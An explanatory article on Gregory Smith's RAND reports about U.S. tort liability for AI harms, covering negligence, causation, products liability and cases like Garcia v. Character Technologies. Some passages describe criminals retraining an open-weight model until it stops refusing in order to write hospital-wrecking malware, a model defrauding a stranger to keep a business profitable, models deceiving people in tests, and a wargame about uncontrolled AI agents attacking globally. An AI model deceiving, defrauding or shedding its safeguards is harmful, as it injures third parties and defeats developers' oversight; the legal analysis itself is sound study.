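# Gregory Smith of RAND on U.S. tort law and harms from AI

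## Who is Gregory Smith, and what did RAND publish on AI liability?

Gregory Smith is a policy analyst at RAND, a nonprofit public policy research organization in Santa Monica, California. In 2024 he co-wrote two RAND reports on how U.S. tort law applies to harms from artificial intelligence. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Familiar tort cases involve car crashes, surgical errors and faulty appliances. Smith and his co-authors examined a newer kind of case, in which an AI model injures people or helps someone else injure them, and asked when the company that built the model has to pay.

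Smith has a bachelor's degree in history from Princeton and a law degree (J.D.) from Columbia. He was formerly a visiting fellow at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA). His FIIA profile lists research on emerging technologies and national security, above all AI, and on the U.S. defense industry, joint production of advanced munitions with partner countries, and industrial policy. His profile at Lawfare, a site on law and national security, adds AI governance and competition between great powers. Both profiles list him as a policy analyst at RAND, and neither mentions liability. RAND was still publishing his work in April 2026.

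Much of Smith's recent work deals with hypothetical AI crises. RAND runs two-hour exercises in which ten to 16 people, often playing the president's senior security advisers, respond to an imagined emergency involving advanced AI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, reported on four runs in which a global cyberattack turned out to come from AI agents that nobody controlled. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, covered six runs of a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at every intellectual task. Smith also worked on Shenk, Chessen and colleagues' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), for which 119 participants in ten exercises responded to a pandemic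 caused by an AI-generated virus. In the cyberattack report, Smith and his co-authors expected U.S. policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises and incidents, because nobody can foresee enough to settle it in advance. Tort law, too, mostly responds after someone has been hurt.

### Two reports for two audiences

Smith is the lead author of *Liability for Harms from AI Systems* (2024), the "liability report" for short, which he wrote with Karlyn Stanley, Krystyna Marcinek, Paul Cormarie and Salil Gunashekar. RAND had released it by late November 2024. Smith is also the second author of *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, which its subtitle calls a primer. He wrote it with Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, the first author, and Conor Downey, the third. RAND had released the primer by 9 October 2024. A claim in either work belongs to all of its authors,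 not to Smith in particular.

The liability report is part of a series of short papers on what U.S. lawmakers might learn from the European Union's AI Act, a broad law on the development, testing and use of AI that entered into force on 1 August 2024. In RAND's overview of the series, *Risk-Based AI Regulation* (2024), the researchers describe their method as a rapid review of recent literature. They wrote mainly for the staff of U.S. legislators, aimed to start discussion, and did not try to be comprehensive. They "refrain from offering definitive recommendations" and set out options for the United States to consider.

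According to insideAI News' *RAND AI Governance Series* (2024), the opening papers included one on general-purpose AI models, which offered options for moving the United States closer to the EU on standard-setting, reporting requirements and incident tracking. Another, on privacy, discussed compulsory audits and limits on the data that companies may collect.

American tort law is relevant to a series about a European statute because the EU wrote rules for AI companies to follow before harm occurs, while the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI when the series appeared. The United States therefore relied more on general law, which courts apply after harm occurs. Ramakrishnan makes this point in his own later article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, where he calls the existing advance regulation of the most capable models "anemic" and concludes that tort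 law will largely govern their development until this changes.

The liability report is a rapid literature review, which is a good way to find out which questions lawyers are asking but a much weaker basis for predicting how a judge in, say, Ohio will answer them. The authors therefore seem right to prefer options over recommendations.

The primer is longer and more specialized than the liability report. RAND lists it at 65 pages under its Global and Emerging Risks division, and the contents list names the Technology and Security Policy Center. It is written for AI developers, policymakers and other people without legal training who want to know how much liability AI development may bring and how a developer can reduce it. It is mainly about large-scale harm that a model might cause directly or that a person might cause by using one, rather than cases like a defective chatbot giving one customer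 bad advice.

This description of the primer is based on RAND's published summary and the table of contents. After a short technical review of AI and a chapter on the nature of tort law, the primer covers negligence, the failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken, in about twelve pages. About nine pages cover products liability, the rules that make sellers liable for injuries from defective products. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which does not require proof of carelessness, gets three pages, and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights the public shares, gets two. The last legal chapter covers two possible protections for developers: the First Amendment, which protects speech, and Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that shields online services from many claims over content that other people supply.

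Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) conclude that developers face "considerable liability exposure" under existing law, particularly if they neglect rigorous safety practices, and that careful developers can reduce it. They also conclude that nobody can yet say how courts will apply several of the relevant doctrines to AI. This uncertainty can itself expose a company to a large loss, because the company cannot tell which rule a court will use.

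Of the three authors, Ramakrishnan has the clearest record as a specialist in tort law. He and Mark Geistfeld of New York University are reporters, or principal drafters, for an American Law Institute project that is developing principles for courts, described in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. RAND's later *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by a different author, summarizes a panel discussion and covers a wider range of tools, including regulatory sandboxes and safe harbors.

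### What tort law is and who makes it

A tort case is a private dispute in which an injured person (the plaintiff) sues the person or company allegedly responsible (the defendant), usually for money. The plaintiff can sue without a prosecutor's involvement. In most tort cases, the plaintiff only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in a criminal trial.

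Most of this law is common law, which judges make by deciding cases. When a court gives its reasons for a decision, later courts in the same state follow the rule behind it or explain why the new case differs. When a new technology arrives, courts reason by analogy from earlier cases. The car is a standard example. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), the New York Court of Appeals allowed a driver to sue a car's manufacturer after a defective wheel collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with the manufacturer. Earlier courts had generally refused such claims unless the product was of an especially dangerous kind. The judges extended that exception without any statute on automobile liability, and courts in other states adopted the same rule over the following decades.

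A legislature can change any of this by statute, but until it does, the general rules apply. In a May 2024 article for Lawfare, Ramakrishnan and his co-authors started from the premise that tort law covers a vast range of risky activities by default, so frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, are already subject to it. Their primer likewise treats the duty to take reasonable care as binding on developers whether or not a legislature ever passes a law about AI.

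Each American state has its own tort law, however, and the state's highest court is the final authority on it. The U.S. Supreme Court cannot correct a state court's reading of that state's common law unless a federal question is involved, and a federal court that hears an ordinary injury claim between citizens of different states has to apply state law. Some federal tort law exists too, but its scope is much narrower. Over two centuries, the states have come to differ on points that decide cases. The primer notes that states have taken different positions on whether a defendant is liable for enabling somebody else to misuse a gun, and that a similar split over AI would not be surprising.

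Much of American tort law, however, now has similar wording from state to state because of the Restatements of the law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors. A Restatement organizes the common law of a subject, which comes from court decisions, into numbered rules like those of a code, with comments and examples. Restatements aren't binding by themselves, but courts often adopt their rules, especially on questions that are new to their state.

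The American Law Institute's AI project could have a similar influence. The institute's council approved the project in October 2024, with the aim of developing principles for assigning responsibility for AI harms, "grounded in existing common-law tort doctrines", to help courts, regulators and technologists. A judge with a first AI case and no local precedent would have an obvious reason to consult these principles, though judges across the fifty states might not all interpret them the same way.

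### What a court can order

The primer's chapter on the nature of tort law covers three remedies. The ordinary one is compensatory damages, which are meant to put the plaintiff, as far as money can, in the position he or she would have been in without the tort. They cover medical bills, lost earnings and damaged property, and usually pain and suffering. The award grows with the injury, so a brief lapse of care that injures ten thousand people can cost far more than gross carelessness that injures one.

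Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish and deter. They generally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct rather than ordinary carelessness. State rules differ sharply. Texas caps punitive damages by statute, and Nebraska does not allow them.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. It is of little use to a person whose injury is complete, but it is useful when harm is continuing or about to happen. In principle, a court could order a company to stop offering a dangerous product. If the court awarded only damages, the company could choose to pay them and keep selling.

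### Why one harm can become many lawsuits

Suppose a criminal uses a California developer's AI model to shut down hospital computers in Ohio, Texas and Nebraska, and patients in all three states die or are injured. (This example is not from the primer.) The patients and their families have separate claims. Many would prefer to sue in their home state, and they can if the court there has authority over the out-of-state company.

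Before considering whether the developer was careless, each court then has to decide which state's tort law to use, under its own state's choice-of-law rules. Some states start from the law of the place where the injury occurred. Most now weigh several connections, such as where the injury happened, where the defendant acted and where the parties are based. The Nebraska families would probably get no punitive damages under Nebraska law, while the Texas families might get them up to a cap. Lawyers on both sides would have reason to argue for California law on some issues and against it on others.

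That question usually goes to a jury of laypeople, who apply a broad standard such as "reasonable care" to the particular facts. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe this as another source of unpredictability. Two juries can hear nearly the same evidence about the same model and disagree, and no appeals court can reconcile a verdict in Ohio with one in Texas on a point of state law. The researchers therefore predict in the primer that, after a large harm that affects many states, a developer may face many costly suits under potentially different liability rules. They add that if the damage is large enough, the combined liability could bankrupt the company.

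American procedure softens this somewhat. A panel of federal judges can send related federal cases to one court for the stages before trial, so that the same document requests and witness interviews aren't repeated hundreds of times. This may greatly reduce the number of separate proceedings, but not the number of legal rules that apply, because the judge must still use the tort law of each state concerned. Cases that belong in state court stay outside the arrangement. The differences between state laws are also one reason federal courts often refuse to let injured people from all over the country sue together in a single class action.

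Some writers see the variation among states as a fault that lawmakers or courts should fix. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*, for example, includes an argument for consistency across the states in how products liability applies to AI. For now, a developer that wants to avoid liability in every state has to plan for the strictest one in which its model might do damage. For a general-purpose model available online, that could be any state.

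Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that the cost of so much litigation gives developers and their insurers a strong reason to settle before a verdict, even when they might have won. A settlement pays the plaintiff but produces no ruling. If most of the early AI cases settle, judges will have few precedents to work from, and the next developer will face the same uncertainty that pushed the earlier parties to settle.

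## When would an AI developer be negligent, and who answers when several parties were involved?

A plaintiff suing for negligence has to prove five elements: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it by being careless, the carelessness in fact caused harm, the harm was a foreseeable enough result of the conduct (lawyers call this proximate cause), and the injury was of a kind that courts compensate. Courts divide these elements slightly differently, but a plaintiff who fails to prove any one of them loses. In a case against an AI developer, duty looks like the easiest element to prove, and causation may be the hardest.

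### Duty

AI developers owe a duty of reasonable care even without a new statute because, according to the primer, it is a general duty not to harm other people or their property, whatever the industry. The duty doesn't depend on a contract either. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger. A hospital patient who has never used a model or agreed to its terms of service can therefore sue the developer.

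The legal scholar Bryan Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, agrees that courts need no new statute, and adds that defendants in most negligence cases don't contest duty. But a passerby has no duty to rescue a stranger, and nobody has a general duty to stop other people from doing harm, unless, for example, the defendant had custody of the wrongdoer or made the danger worse. A developer whose model a criminal misused would probably argue that it had no duty to stop the criminal, and the victim would answer that releasing the model made the danger worse. Choi also thinks some courts might find no duty to distant victims of a free AI service if nobody could have foreseen them when the company released it. A "no duty" ruling helps defendants because it blocks a whole category of claims before a jury hears any of them.

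### Breach and industry custom

A defendant breaches the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would in the same position. The standard is objective. According to Choi, an unpaid hobbyist who builds a model has to know what a reasonably prudent AI modeler would know, and ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse. Neither the hobbyist nor a large company has to adopt cutting-edge research that few people use.

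Juries need some way to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, and industry custom is some of the best evidence they can get. If most developers test their models for a certain danger, the test is evidently practical and affordable, and a company that skipped it has some explaining to do. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey list precautions that developers may wish to take for this reason:

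- testing models for dangerous capabilities
- fine-tuning models (training them further) to limit unsafe behavior
- monitoring how customers use models that run on the developer's own servers
- protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft
- installing reasonably robust safeguards against misuse
- releasing models in ways that make it hard for outsiders to remove those safeguards

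A developer can skip a common precaution if it does something comparably rigorous instead. The researchers also say safety-minded companies can raise the standard for their competitors by publishing their procedures and having industry bodies adopt them.

Following industry custom helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company could likewise lose a negligence case even if it took every precaution its competitors did.

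Hand also gave the best-known version of the cost-benefit test for carelessness, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if it would cost less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $2 million precaution would remove a 1% risk of a $500 million harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so leaving the precaution out looks negligent. At a 0.4% risk, the expected harm would equal the cost of the precaution, and at 0.2% it would be only $1 million, so leaving the precaution out would look reasonable.

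For a new kind of AI accident, nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell 0.2% from 1%, and the two sides' experts would disagree about the figure. The burden of a safeguard also includes more than engineering costs. The public loses out if a safeguard makes a model refuse legitimate requests from hospital security staff, and Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it can take such lost benefits into account.

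Industry custom is useful as evidence only where a custom exists. *Navigating AI liability* (2024), a news summary that appears to describe the liability report, lists industry standards and safety practices among the things courts may consult, but calls them underdeveloped for AI. The primer puts more weight on industry practice. Both can be right, since testing for dangerous capabilities can be common among leading companies even if nobody agrees on how much testing is enough. But a plaintiff would find it much easier to win against a developer that did no testing than against one whose testing was too brief. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, add that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify their safety claims or establish liability.

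Choi draws a different conclusion from the lack of agreed standards. After decades of trying, software engineers still disagree about what counts as reasonable development practice. Choi suggests that the customary-care standard courts already apply to doctors and lawyers may suit AI better. Under it, professionals are liable for departing from an established practice of their field, and following a respectable minority school is enough to avoid liability. Custom would then largely determine whether a developer had breached its duty, whereas under ordinary negligence it is only evidence. Developers would have more room to try different methods, but the rule in *The T.J. Hooper* would lose much of its force, which seems a real drawback in an industry whose companies are racing each other. Choi responds that experts would have to state the industry's customs openly in court, and that obviously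 unacceptable practices would still lead to liability.

More broadly, Choi wants courts to examine the people who build AI. Rules about a model's technical features or product defects let engineers distance themselves from the harm, while a negligence case examines their design, testing and maintenance decisions. If courts treat those engineers as ordinary employees, the employer shares liability for their carelessness on the job, which may tempt companies to hand risky work to outside contractors. If courts treat them as professionals, their position would be more like that of physicians. However, according to a review in Jotwell, Choi's longer article, *AI Malpractice* (2024), concludes that strict liability is preferable in the near term.

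### A malfunction rule

A plaintiff usually doesn't know how a developer trained or tested its model. They can demand documents, but need an expert to interpret them. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent experts used to work for the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

He therefore proposes a malfunction rule within negligence. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could infer carelessness from the behavior, but would not have to. In a more aggressive version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Courts already allow a similar inference under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") when an accident is of a type that ordinarily results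 from negligence.

The proposal is also weakest on that condition. If even the most careful developers cannot stop their models from occasionally behaving terribly, then terrible behavior is poor evidence that a developer was careless. Ramakrishnan expects that plaintiffs in the worst cases could usually find enough evidence of carelessness anyway. The rule would mainly make such cases cheaper to bring and more predictable. Plaintiffs would still have to prove causation.

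### Factual cause

Conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In Choi's example of a fully autonomous car that hits a highway barrier, few people would doubt that the automated driving caused the crash. But a negligence plaintiff also has to connect the injury to the developer's carelessness. If the alleged carelessness was a missing safety test, the developer can argue that the test would have found nothing, or that a fix for any problem it found would have failed.

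Lior (2024) describes the "black box" problem as the main challenge AI poses to tort law. Neither the user nor the programmer of a model can see how it reached a decision, which makes it hard to link a particular person's mistake to the harm. To test causation, engineers can sometimes rerun the same prompts on a corrected version of the model, but language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the result may be a probability. A plaintiff only needs to show that causation is more likely than not. If the original model misbehaved in 90 runs out of 100 and the corrected one in 30 (invented numbers), that would probably be persuasive evidence, but it probably would not be if the corrected one misbehaved in 80.

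Some victims will never make this argument. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a criminal who uses AI to steal a person's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved.

The supply chain makes proof harder still. One company may train a model, a second fine-tune it, a third build it into an app, and a customer use the app carelessly. Beatriz Botero Arcila, in research for Mozilla (2025), calls this the "problem of many hands". *Navigating AI liability* also lists this difficulty, and names developers, deployers and end users as the possible defendants. More than one of them can be a factual cause of the same injury. If the injury would not have happened without both a developer's careless testing and a deployer's careless monitoring, both can be liable.

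### Proximate cause and misuse

Even if carelessness caused the harm, a court can decline to impose liability when the harm was too remote or unforeseeable. A developer could argue that nobody expected the model to behave as it did. Mackenzie Arnold, in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, warned that courts may treat harm from a model's unexpected capabilities as unforeseeable and leave the victims without compensation. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Journal of Tort Law, rejects this argument when the developer's only point is that the exact path to the injury was new or obscure. Choi also finds the argument weak, because a defendant needs to foresee only the general kind of harm, and a company that releases a volatile system without proper controls has reason to expect trouble. California's Assembly Bill 316, which Ramakrishnan cites among recent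 liability statutes, bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

Deliberate misuse by a person is harder to predict. According to Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else to do harm if that harm was reasonably foreseeable. But "foreseeable" is a flexible term, and some courts in practice require that the misuse was especially easy to foresee. Plaintiffs in AI cases can point out that experts publicly debate the misuse of AI and that leading developers take precautions against it. Developers can reply that many of the feared harms have never happened, though that argument gets weaker with every incident.

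Some courts may refuse to hold AI developers liable even for foreseeable misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare AI with guns, whose makers can foresee that some buyers will shoot people. They note that some courts have shielded manufacturers from suits over foreseeable misuse, partly because the courts thought such liability socially undesirable or too difficult to administer. A judge worried about the future of AI research could use the same reasoning to protect a developer. Other courts, however, have let suits over mass shootings go ahead.

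The comparison with gun makers is useful for seeing how state courts might divide, but federal law treats the two industries differently. Since 2005 the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act has blocked most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes committed with their products. No comparable statute protects AI developers. Developers can also take precautions that gun makers cannot, such as monitoring how customers use a model on the company's own servers and cutting off suspicious accounts, so a plaintiff can allege more failures to take care.

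### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a company trains a model to refuse requests for help with computer attacks, and then posts the weights online for anyone to download. A criminal retrains the model until it stops refusing, runs it on servers rented from a cloud company, and uses it to write software that wrecks a hospital's computer systems. The hospital had ignored a warning about a security hole. The damage comes to $10 million. (The case is invented.)

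The criminal is plainly liable, but the hospital may never find the criminal, and most criminals cannot pay $10 million. So the hospital's lawyers will look at the developer. Whether the developer was careless depends on what it did before release, including whether it tested the model's ability to write such software and tried to strip the safeguards itself. It could also have kept the weights private and offered the model through its own servers, and the primer lists the manner of release among its precautions.

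The hospital then has to show that better conduct by the developer would have prevented the attack. If it argues only that the safeguards were weak, the developer can reply that the criminal would have removed stronger ones too. The hospital has a better chance of proving causation if it argues that the developer should never have posted the weights, unless an equally capable model was already available for download.

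People have been stripping the safeguards from downloadable models and posting the results since at least 2023, so a developer can hardly claim that this was unforeseeable. Choi, however, thinks a developer has a stronger claim that harm was unforeseeable when outsiders have retrained the model and it behaves very differently from the original. Ramakrishnan considers a related case, in which a user downloads an open model and it answers a question by defaming an innocent person. He thinks the victim should plausibly have a claim if the developer took no care to prevent harmful answers. If the developer did install safeguards and somebody else removed them, he finds it much less clear, because such claims might make releasing open models too expensive. That is a serious reason for limiting liability, but it has little to do with foreseeability. A court that wants to protect open release would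 do better to say so directly, as some courts did for guns.

The cloud company was probably not careless if it had no warning, and the criminal could have rented servers elsewhere. The case against it would be stronger if it had ignored strong evidence of the attack. Ramakrishnan favors holding suppliers, data providers and commercial testing firms liable at least when their negligence is egregious. He suggests that courts might require proof of gross negligence or recklessness before holding many of them liable, and he would consider exempting nonprofit safety testers altogether.

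The criminal in this example is both deployer and user. If a business had instead sold the criminal access to the stripped model, the business would be an obvious defendant, because it would have known the safeguards were gone and could have watched for attacks and stopped them.

The hospital was also careless, and a warning about a security hole makes an attack foreseeable. In most states, the hospital's share of the fault would reduce what it can collect, and in a few it could collect nothing. Injured patients might also sue the hospital.

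Suppose a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the criminal, 20% to the developer and 10% to the hospital, and the criminal cannot pay. The hospital cannot recover its own 10%, which leaves $9 million of its $10 million loss. In a state where each liable defendant must pay the whole award if the others cannot, the developer owes $9 million. In a state that limits each defendant to its own share, the developer owes $2 million, and the hospital bears the criminal's $7 million.

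### Which injuries count

A negligence claim requires an injury, so a developer could release a model without any testing and owe nothing in tort if no harm followed. The standard injuries are bodily harm and property damage, along with the resulting lost wages and medical bills. The hospital's wrecked equipment should qualify, though lawyers could argue over whether lost data does.

Courts are much less willing to compensate people for negligence that causes only financial loss or emotional distress. Ramakrishnan thinks this leaves serious gaps, which he calls "remedial black holes." In one of his examples, a user tells a model to keep an online business profitable, and the model defrauds a stranger to do it. In another, a chatbot has sexualized conversations with a child, who suffers severe distress. Under the usual rules, neither victim could recover from a careless developer, because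 the developer had no duty to guard against that type of loss.

Ramakrishnan proposes a wider duty, under which developers would have to take reasonable care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing distress, since a company might then owe money to users who grieve when it retires a chatbot they love. For support in existing law, he cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a negligent-supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, even though the loss was purely financial. The bank allegedly had reason to know that the employee was a risk. He argues that a developer is more closely connected to the wrong than the bank was, because it made the model that committed the fraud.

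The analogy is good but has limits, because the bank's employee had a record of suspicious conduct, while a developer may know only that models like its own sometimes deceive people in tests. Many judges may prefer to leave such a new duty to legislators. The wider duty is Ramakrishnan's own proposal, made two years after the primer.

### Juries, settlements and the *Garcia* case

If a judge lets a misuse case proceed, the jury decides whether the developer took enough care to guard against that particular misuse. The developer has to weigh the risk of losing at trial against the price of a settlement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its lawyers see a 20% chance of a $50 million verdict and expect a trial to cost $5 million. Going to trial would then cost $15 million on average, so any settlement below that is attractive. If a malfunction rule raised the chance of losing to 30%,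 the average cost would rise to $20 million. A rule about evidence can therefore change what victims receive even if no jury applies it.

Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and that a final judgment can take years or decades. But the prospect of a long and expensive lawsuit can push developers to be careful.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in a federal court in Florida, was an early test of these ideas. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot before he took his own life in February 2024. Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google for negligence, among other things. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit. The negligence claim was among those allowed to proceed, according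 to Fathom, an AI policy group.

The ruling fits the view that a developer can owe a duty of care even if no statute addresses AI. Ramakrishnan sees it as some initial evidence that plaintiffs in egregious cases will be able to reach a jury. But at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the court did not decide whether the company had been careless or had caused the death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case and four related ones from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, so no jury decided either question.

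*Garcia* also involved no criminal between the chatbot and the victim. A suit filed against OpenAI in California in December 2025 comes closer to the misuse problem. It alleges that ChatGPT validated a man's delusion that his mother was conspiring against him, and that he then killed her. A court would have to decide whether a killing by a user was a foreseeable result of how the company built and released ChatGPT before holding OpenAI liable for her death.

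## Is an AI system a product, and when is it defective?

A plaintiff in a negligence case has to show that somebody was careless, but a person injured by a defective product may not have to. In most states, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect that the product had when it left the factory, even if the company took every reasonable precaution. The victim can often sue the distributor and the retailer too. So if an AI model is a product, the people it injures have a second way to claim compensation, whereas if it is a service, they usually have to prove negligence.

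Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts developed the stricter rule in the mid-20th century in response to mass production. A typical case involved a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The victim could not find out what had gone wrong on the assembly line, but the manufacturer could test its bottles, and could insure itself or spread the cost of injuries over the price of every bottle.

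That bottle had a manufacturing defect, meaning that it differed from its intended design. AI models will rarely fail in this way, because every copy of a model is normally the same. Most AI cases would instead involve a dangerous design or a missing warning, and courts now judge both by tests much closer to negligence. This is easy to get wrong, and Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* opens by correcting the previous essay, which had wrongly applied strict liability to design defects. Calling AI a product therefore matters less than the term "strict liability" suggests, though it can still change what a plaintiff has to prove.

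### Product, service or speech?

In 2024 it was unclear whether courts would treat AI systems as products. The primer's chapter on products liability starts with this question, and the news summary *Navigating AI liability* calls it unresolved.

One objection is that software is not a physical thing. According to the lawyers Berbari and Laws, Tennessee's statute defines a product as "any tangible object or goods produced", and Ohio's also requires tangible property. They add that courts used to routinely dismiss claims over software. According to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that a piece of AI software was not a product, and a federal court in Washington State ruled the same about an online video game in 2022. A judge in Ohio or Tennessee may have little room to decide otherwise unless the legislature changes the definition.

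Software can also look like a service. Courts exempt doctors, accountants and architects from strict liability because their work depends on human judgment. A chatbot that answers medical questions does similar work, but no person exercises judgment over each answer, so the reason for the exemption is hard to apply.

A chatbot's answer is also information, which courts have been reluctant to treat as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), people sued the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after they used it to pick mushrooms and fell severely ill. A federal appeals court rejected their products claim because the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a tool. Sharkey mentions a person who needed hospital treatment after an AI system misidentified a poisonous mushroom,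 and asks whether the system's answer was more like the chart or the book.

Sharkey thinks courts should ask whether the reasons for products liability apply to software, rather than whether software is tangible. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on products liability supports her, since it tells courts to consider those reasons when the definition of a product gives no clear answer. It also treats mass-marketed software as a good and custom software as a service. Under this approach, ChatGPT is probably a product, while a model fine-tuned to imitate one law firm's work might be a service. She would also look for the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply. In *Brookes v. Lyft*, a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app forced drivers to look away from the road. A Florida court treated the app as a product, largely because Lyft was in the best position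 to control the danger.

Sharkey's approach is more useful than a test of tangibility, and it goes further than the RAND reports, which leave open whether AI is a product. But mass production alone isn't enough to decide whether something is a product. Courts have rejected product liability claims over diet books, even though a best-selling diet book is mass-produced and can hurt many readers. Judges who followed Sharkey would still need a way to distinguish defective software from bad ideas.

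Sharkey's argument about supply chains also seems too broad. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court held that equipment makers could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that other companies added later. Sharkey suggests that the maker of an image generator might also have to warn or add safeguards once it learns that users are retraining the model on child sexual abuse material. However, *DeVries* was a maritime case, and the Court limited the duty to products that require the dangerous part, whereas an image generator can be used without retraining.

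Ramakrishnan is open to classifying AI models as products, but thinks the case for it is weaker than many scholars suppose. Products liability covers only goods sold or distributed commercially. Suppose a thief steals a badly guarded model and uses it to kill people, or a developer uses an unreleased model as its own sales agent and the model encourages a psychotic person's delusions until he attacks his brother. The developer has not sold or distributed the model in either case, so the victims would have to rely on negligence law.

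Ramakrishnan also worries that telling jurors to consider an "alternative design" would distract them from the developer's worst mistake, which may be that it tested too little or that its staff missed signs of misuse.

### A dangerous drug dose

Suppose a woman asks a general-purpose chatbot how much of a common painkiller she can take in a day. It gives a figure three times the safe limit, she follows it, and her liver fails. A line at the bottom of the screen warned that the chatbot can make mistakes. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a real suit with some similarities, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive.

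Most courts would apply a risk-utility test to the chatbot's design. A design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and the main evidence is usually a safer design that the company could reasonably have used. The 1998 Restatement requires the plaintiff to identify one, though Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted a test that demanding. Here the obvious safer design is a chatbot that checks every dose against a drug database before it answers.

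Suppose the chatbot answers 10 million dosing questions a year and gets one in 100,000 dangerously wrong. If one in ten of those 100 wrong answers leads to an injury that costs $400,000, the yearly harm is $4 million. A database check that prevents nine of the ten injuries saves $3.6 million. If the check costs $2 million, the design without it looks defective. If the check costs $6 million, or makes the chatbot refuse so many legitimate questions from nurses that $6 million in benefits is lost, the woman probably loses.

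This is very close to Learned Hand's calculation for negligence, except that it judges the product instead of the company's conduct. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court reasoned that a jury could not find a car's design free of defects and also find the company negligent in designing it. The burden of proof can still differ. A California plaintiff must show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If the evidence on risks and benefits were evenly balanced, the woman would win on this claim but lose on ordinary negligence.

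Under the consumer expectations test, a product is instead defective if it was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The price of the database check doesn't matter, so she could win even if it cost $6 million and the company had tested the model with great care. Her lawyer would argue that nobody expects a threefold overdose from a confident answer. The company would reply that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, and that it warned her of this in the on-screen notice. California courts also reserve this test for products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Millions of people now use chatbots every day, which helps her, but a judge could still decide that chatbot safety is too technical for jurors to judge that way.

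The test works poorly for victims who never used the product. If the woman had given the dose to her young son, he would have had no expectations of the chatbot. Ramakrishnan cites *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), which arose from the Oklahoma City bombing. The court dismissed a claim against a fertilizer manufacturer because the victims could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect.

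The primer discusses consumer expectations together with the malfunction doctrine, which helps plaintiffs who can't identify the defect. If a new car's brakes fail on its first day, a jury can infer a defect from the failure alone. Ramakrishnan borrows from this doctrine in proposing a malfunction rule for negligence. The woman would argue that a tripled dose is just as plain a failure, and she might not need an expert to explain how the company trained the model.

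But the 1998 Restatement defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer manifestly intended. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* says this definition doesn't account for a structural difference between physical goods and AI software. An airbag has specified triggers, so engineers can check whether it did what its maker intended. Nobody specified which dose the chatbot should give, so the developer could say that it intended to build a model that is usually right, and that it succeeded. If a court used consumer expectations to define a malfunction, the woman would have a much better chance of reaching a jury.

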